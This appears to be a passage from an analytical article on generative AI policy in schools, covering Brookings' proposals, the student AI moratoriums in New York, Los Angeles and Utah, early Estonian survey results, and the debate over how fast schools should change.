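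fitzyhistory has a more basic doubt. Reformers have called for different schools for over a century, and the report admits that the structure of schooling has hardly changed. It also says that AI should not drive the change, which leaves fitzyhistory asking what will. The January report asked readers to advance at least one recommendation over three years. fitzyhistory finds this too slow for such an alarming verdict, and a child who starts sixth grade now will have left middle school by then.

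Some of the recommendations don't require such a transformation. A teacher acting alone can have students write an essay in class next week, and a single district can audit its software. The larger aim of replacing what the brief calls "transactional task completion" is more doubtful, because exams, university admissions and parents all reward finished work and good grades. A school that abandons finished work and grades on its own may put its students at a disadvantage.

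### Brookings' later proposals

In August 2026, the Brookings Institution published an article calling for a student AI council in every school. Its members would help teachers redesign assignments, since students are well placed to say which homework a chatbot can finish in a minute. They would also test products, lead discussions about AI, and advise on school policy and purchases. One student argued that members should see the contracts because "it's our data".

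The article also warns that councils without real influence become empty gestures, and that students in poorer schools often get to organise dances while those in richer schools help make decisions. Its examples are a task force at one Indian school and a proposal for a twelve-member council in Austin, Texas, so the benefits for learning are still a prediction.

In July, 98 high-school students representing all 50 states met in Boston for three days to debate and vote on rules for AI in schools (Langreo, 2026, *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*). Their framework emphasises human relationships and judgement and is meant to protect the learning process. These are also Brookings' priorities, though students who spend three days of their summer on AI policy are probably not typical.

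In her September commentary, Winthrop supported the new restrictions on students' AI use. She borrowed the phrase "slow down to go fast" from a district leader who had audited screen time and reviewed teaching methods before introducing new tools. She gave three reasons for slowing down: the risks are real, schools can make exceptions for useful tools, and technology companies have lost parents' trust.

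This position is firmer than the January report's but compatible with it, because the restrictions she praised leave room for narrow use. As evidence on trust, she cites a survey in which 83% of parents believed that children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI. But a parent could believe that and still want a school to use AI for translation or extra practice.

In November, Brookings shifted its focus from tools to the structure of schools. Its *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world* (2026) calls redesigning secondary schools essential and proposes four moves. LAist's *California must redefine college, career readiness in age of AI, report says* (2026) describes what appears to be the same report, which urges the state to adapt its college and career readiness requirements to a workforce changed by AI.

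Focusing on one state partly answers fitzyhistory's question about what could make schools change. If California changed what students must show before they leave school, every high school there would have a reason to change its teaching. The state also needs a plan. PACE (2026), a California research centre, found that individuals' use of AI often outpaces their district's policy and support. Getting Down to Facts' *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools* finds that schools are making decisions about privacy, cheating and purchases without strong shared guidance.

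### Restrictions in New York, Los Angeles and Utah

America's two largest school districts have restricted AI before. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026) reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so soon after. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August, Los Angeles was also considering a more permissive policy.

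New York became stricter again in 2026. In March, New York City Public Schools (2026) published guidance on how staff could use AI safely, invited comments from families and teachers, and received about 6,500. On September 2, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, or two thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026).

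High schools may run limited pilots, and 6sqft's *NYC announces one-year ban on generative AI for public school students* (2026) reports that their students will take "critical thinking" modules about AI twice a year. The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade, according to MeriTalk SLG (2026). Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons. Winthrop lists further exceptions for computer science, vocational courses, disabled students and second-language learners.

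The policy also limits screen time in general. K-12 Dive (2026) reports that the recommended daily caps are 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If test scores rise next summer, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on AI or on screen time were responsible.

Los Angeles went further a few hours after New York's announcement. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes a district-wide moratorium on AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson in digital citizenship. The school board had set up a committee in June to recommend a policy by the following year. LAist reports that the restrictions surprised the committee's chair, though she largely agreed with them.

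In spring 2026, Utah passed a state law that limits both screen use and student AI use, with exceptions similar to New York's. Teachers may use AI for many professional purposes. The three cases differ in how far they allow useful tools, but all restrict teachers' use less than students'.

Winthrop doesn't attribute these policies to the Brookings report, though she would have reason to claim credit for them. She names the 6,500 comments as one factor in New York's decision. Pressure from parents may be part of the outside force that fitzyhistory was looking for, but it has led to restrictions more readily than to new ways of teaching. A district can switch off software in a day but may need years to rewrite its assignments and exams.

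### Measuring the results

New York and Los Angeles began their moratoriums in September, so it is too early to know how they have affected learning. The effects may also be hard to detect. Suppose that 30% of a district's students used AI regularly at school, and that stopping raises their test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. The district's average would rise by only a third as much:

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

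That is smaller than the first-year result of the Khanmigo trial, 0.02, which researchers could not distinguish from zero. Students can also keep using chatbots on their own devices, as many already do when a school blocks them. The moratorium may therefore have changed children's total use very little, so a small change in scores would not show that chatbots are harmless.

Estonia has some first-year results, though they come from surveys. Besides the time they saved, 44% of teachers said the tool helped them spend less effort on delivering knowledge and more on encouraging critical thinking. Students were lukewarm. The tool's net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that the share of students who were unenthusiastic or critical exceeded the share who would strongly recommend it by 27.5 percentage points.

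Many Estonian students also said they turned to AI before asking their teachers, so they talked with their teachers less. The students worried about losing practice in communicating and solving problems together. This is what Brookings' theory predicts, but the results Winthrop reports don't include a comparison with similar students who lacked the tool or a test of what students could do alone.

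### The dispute over pace

The Center on Reinventing Public Education, an American research group, thinks schools are moving too slowly. People interviewed in its *Gap Analysis Brief 2026* (2026) say companies are using AI to rethink how they work, while education leaders argue about whether to allow chatbots. One interviewee wants schools to ask, "Should there even be seventh-grade math?"

These advocates agree with Brookings that adding AI to an unchanged school achieves little, but they want AI to prompt the redesign. The comparison with companies is weak in one respect, because schools set essays so that students learn to write, while a company that produces the same report in half the time has succeeded even if its staff have forgotten how to write one. The trials showed that students can produce better work while learning less.

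In *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education*, the centrist think tank Third Way makes a more moderate case. It argues that schools won't prepare students for a world full of AI by "shutting it out of the classroom", though it also wants schools to strengthen human relationships. The argument is most persuasive for students about to start work. A seven-year-old won't start work for over a decade, by which time today's chatbots will be long out of date, but reading well and judging an argument will still matter. New York's rules follow this distinction by allowing some AI use in high school.

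Supporters of restriction reply that schools should not give children a product whose effects nobody has established. In Los Angeles, parents linked to the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens had prepared speeches asking for a moratorium. The LA Local reports that they edited them at the podium to thank the district instead. The coalition led by Fairplay wants a five-year pause.

Experts cited by Education Week (2026) also argue that restrictions can push companies to remove the most harmful features from their products, and that generative AI's dependence on data puts students' privacy at risk. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, sees a good case for switching off the most problematic features, but she would rather leave the decision to schools and communities than impose one rule on a huge district.

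New York alone has about 900,000 students, so the city could put considerable pressure on companies. That pressure would work better if the city told companies what they must do to be allowed back, such as protecting students' data and showing that students learn more, as measured by a test taken without AI. Otherwise, companies may wait for the year to end, and the city could reverse itself as it did in 2023.

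Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* points to a different problem, that the restrictions apply mainly to students. Brookings also favours letting teachers use AI. But the trials of AI for tutors and teachers had mixed results for pupils, so districts that keep it for teachers have reason to check how it affects pupils too.

A moratorium also makes the dispute harder to settle, because a district can't test a tool with students who aren't allowed to use it. New York could run such tests in its high school pilots by randomly choosing which of the schools that volunteer for a tool start this year and which start next year.
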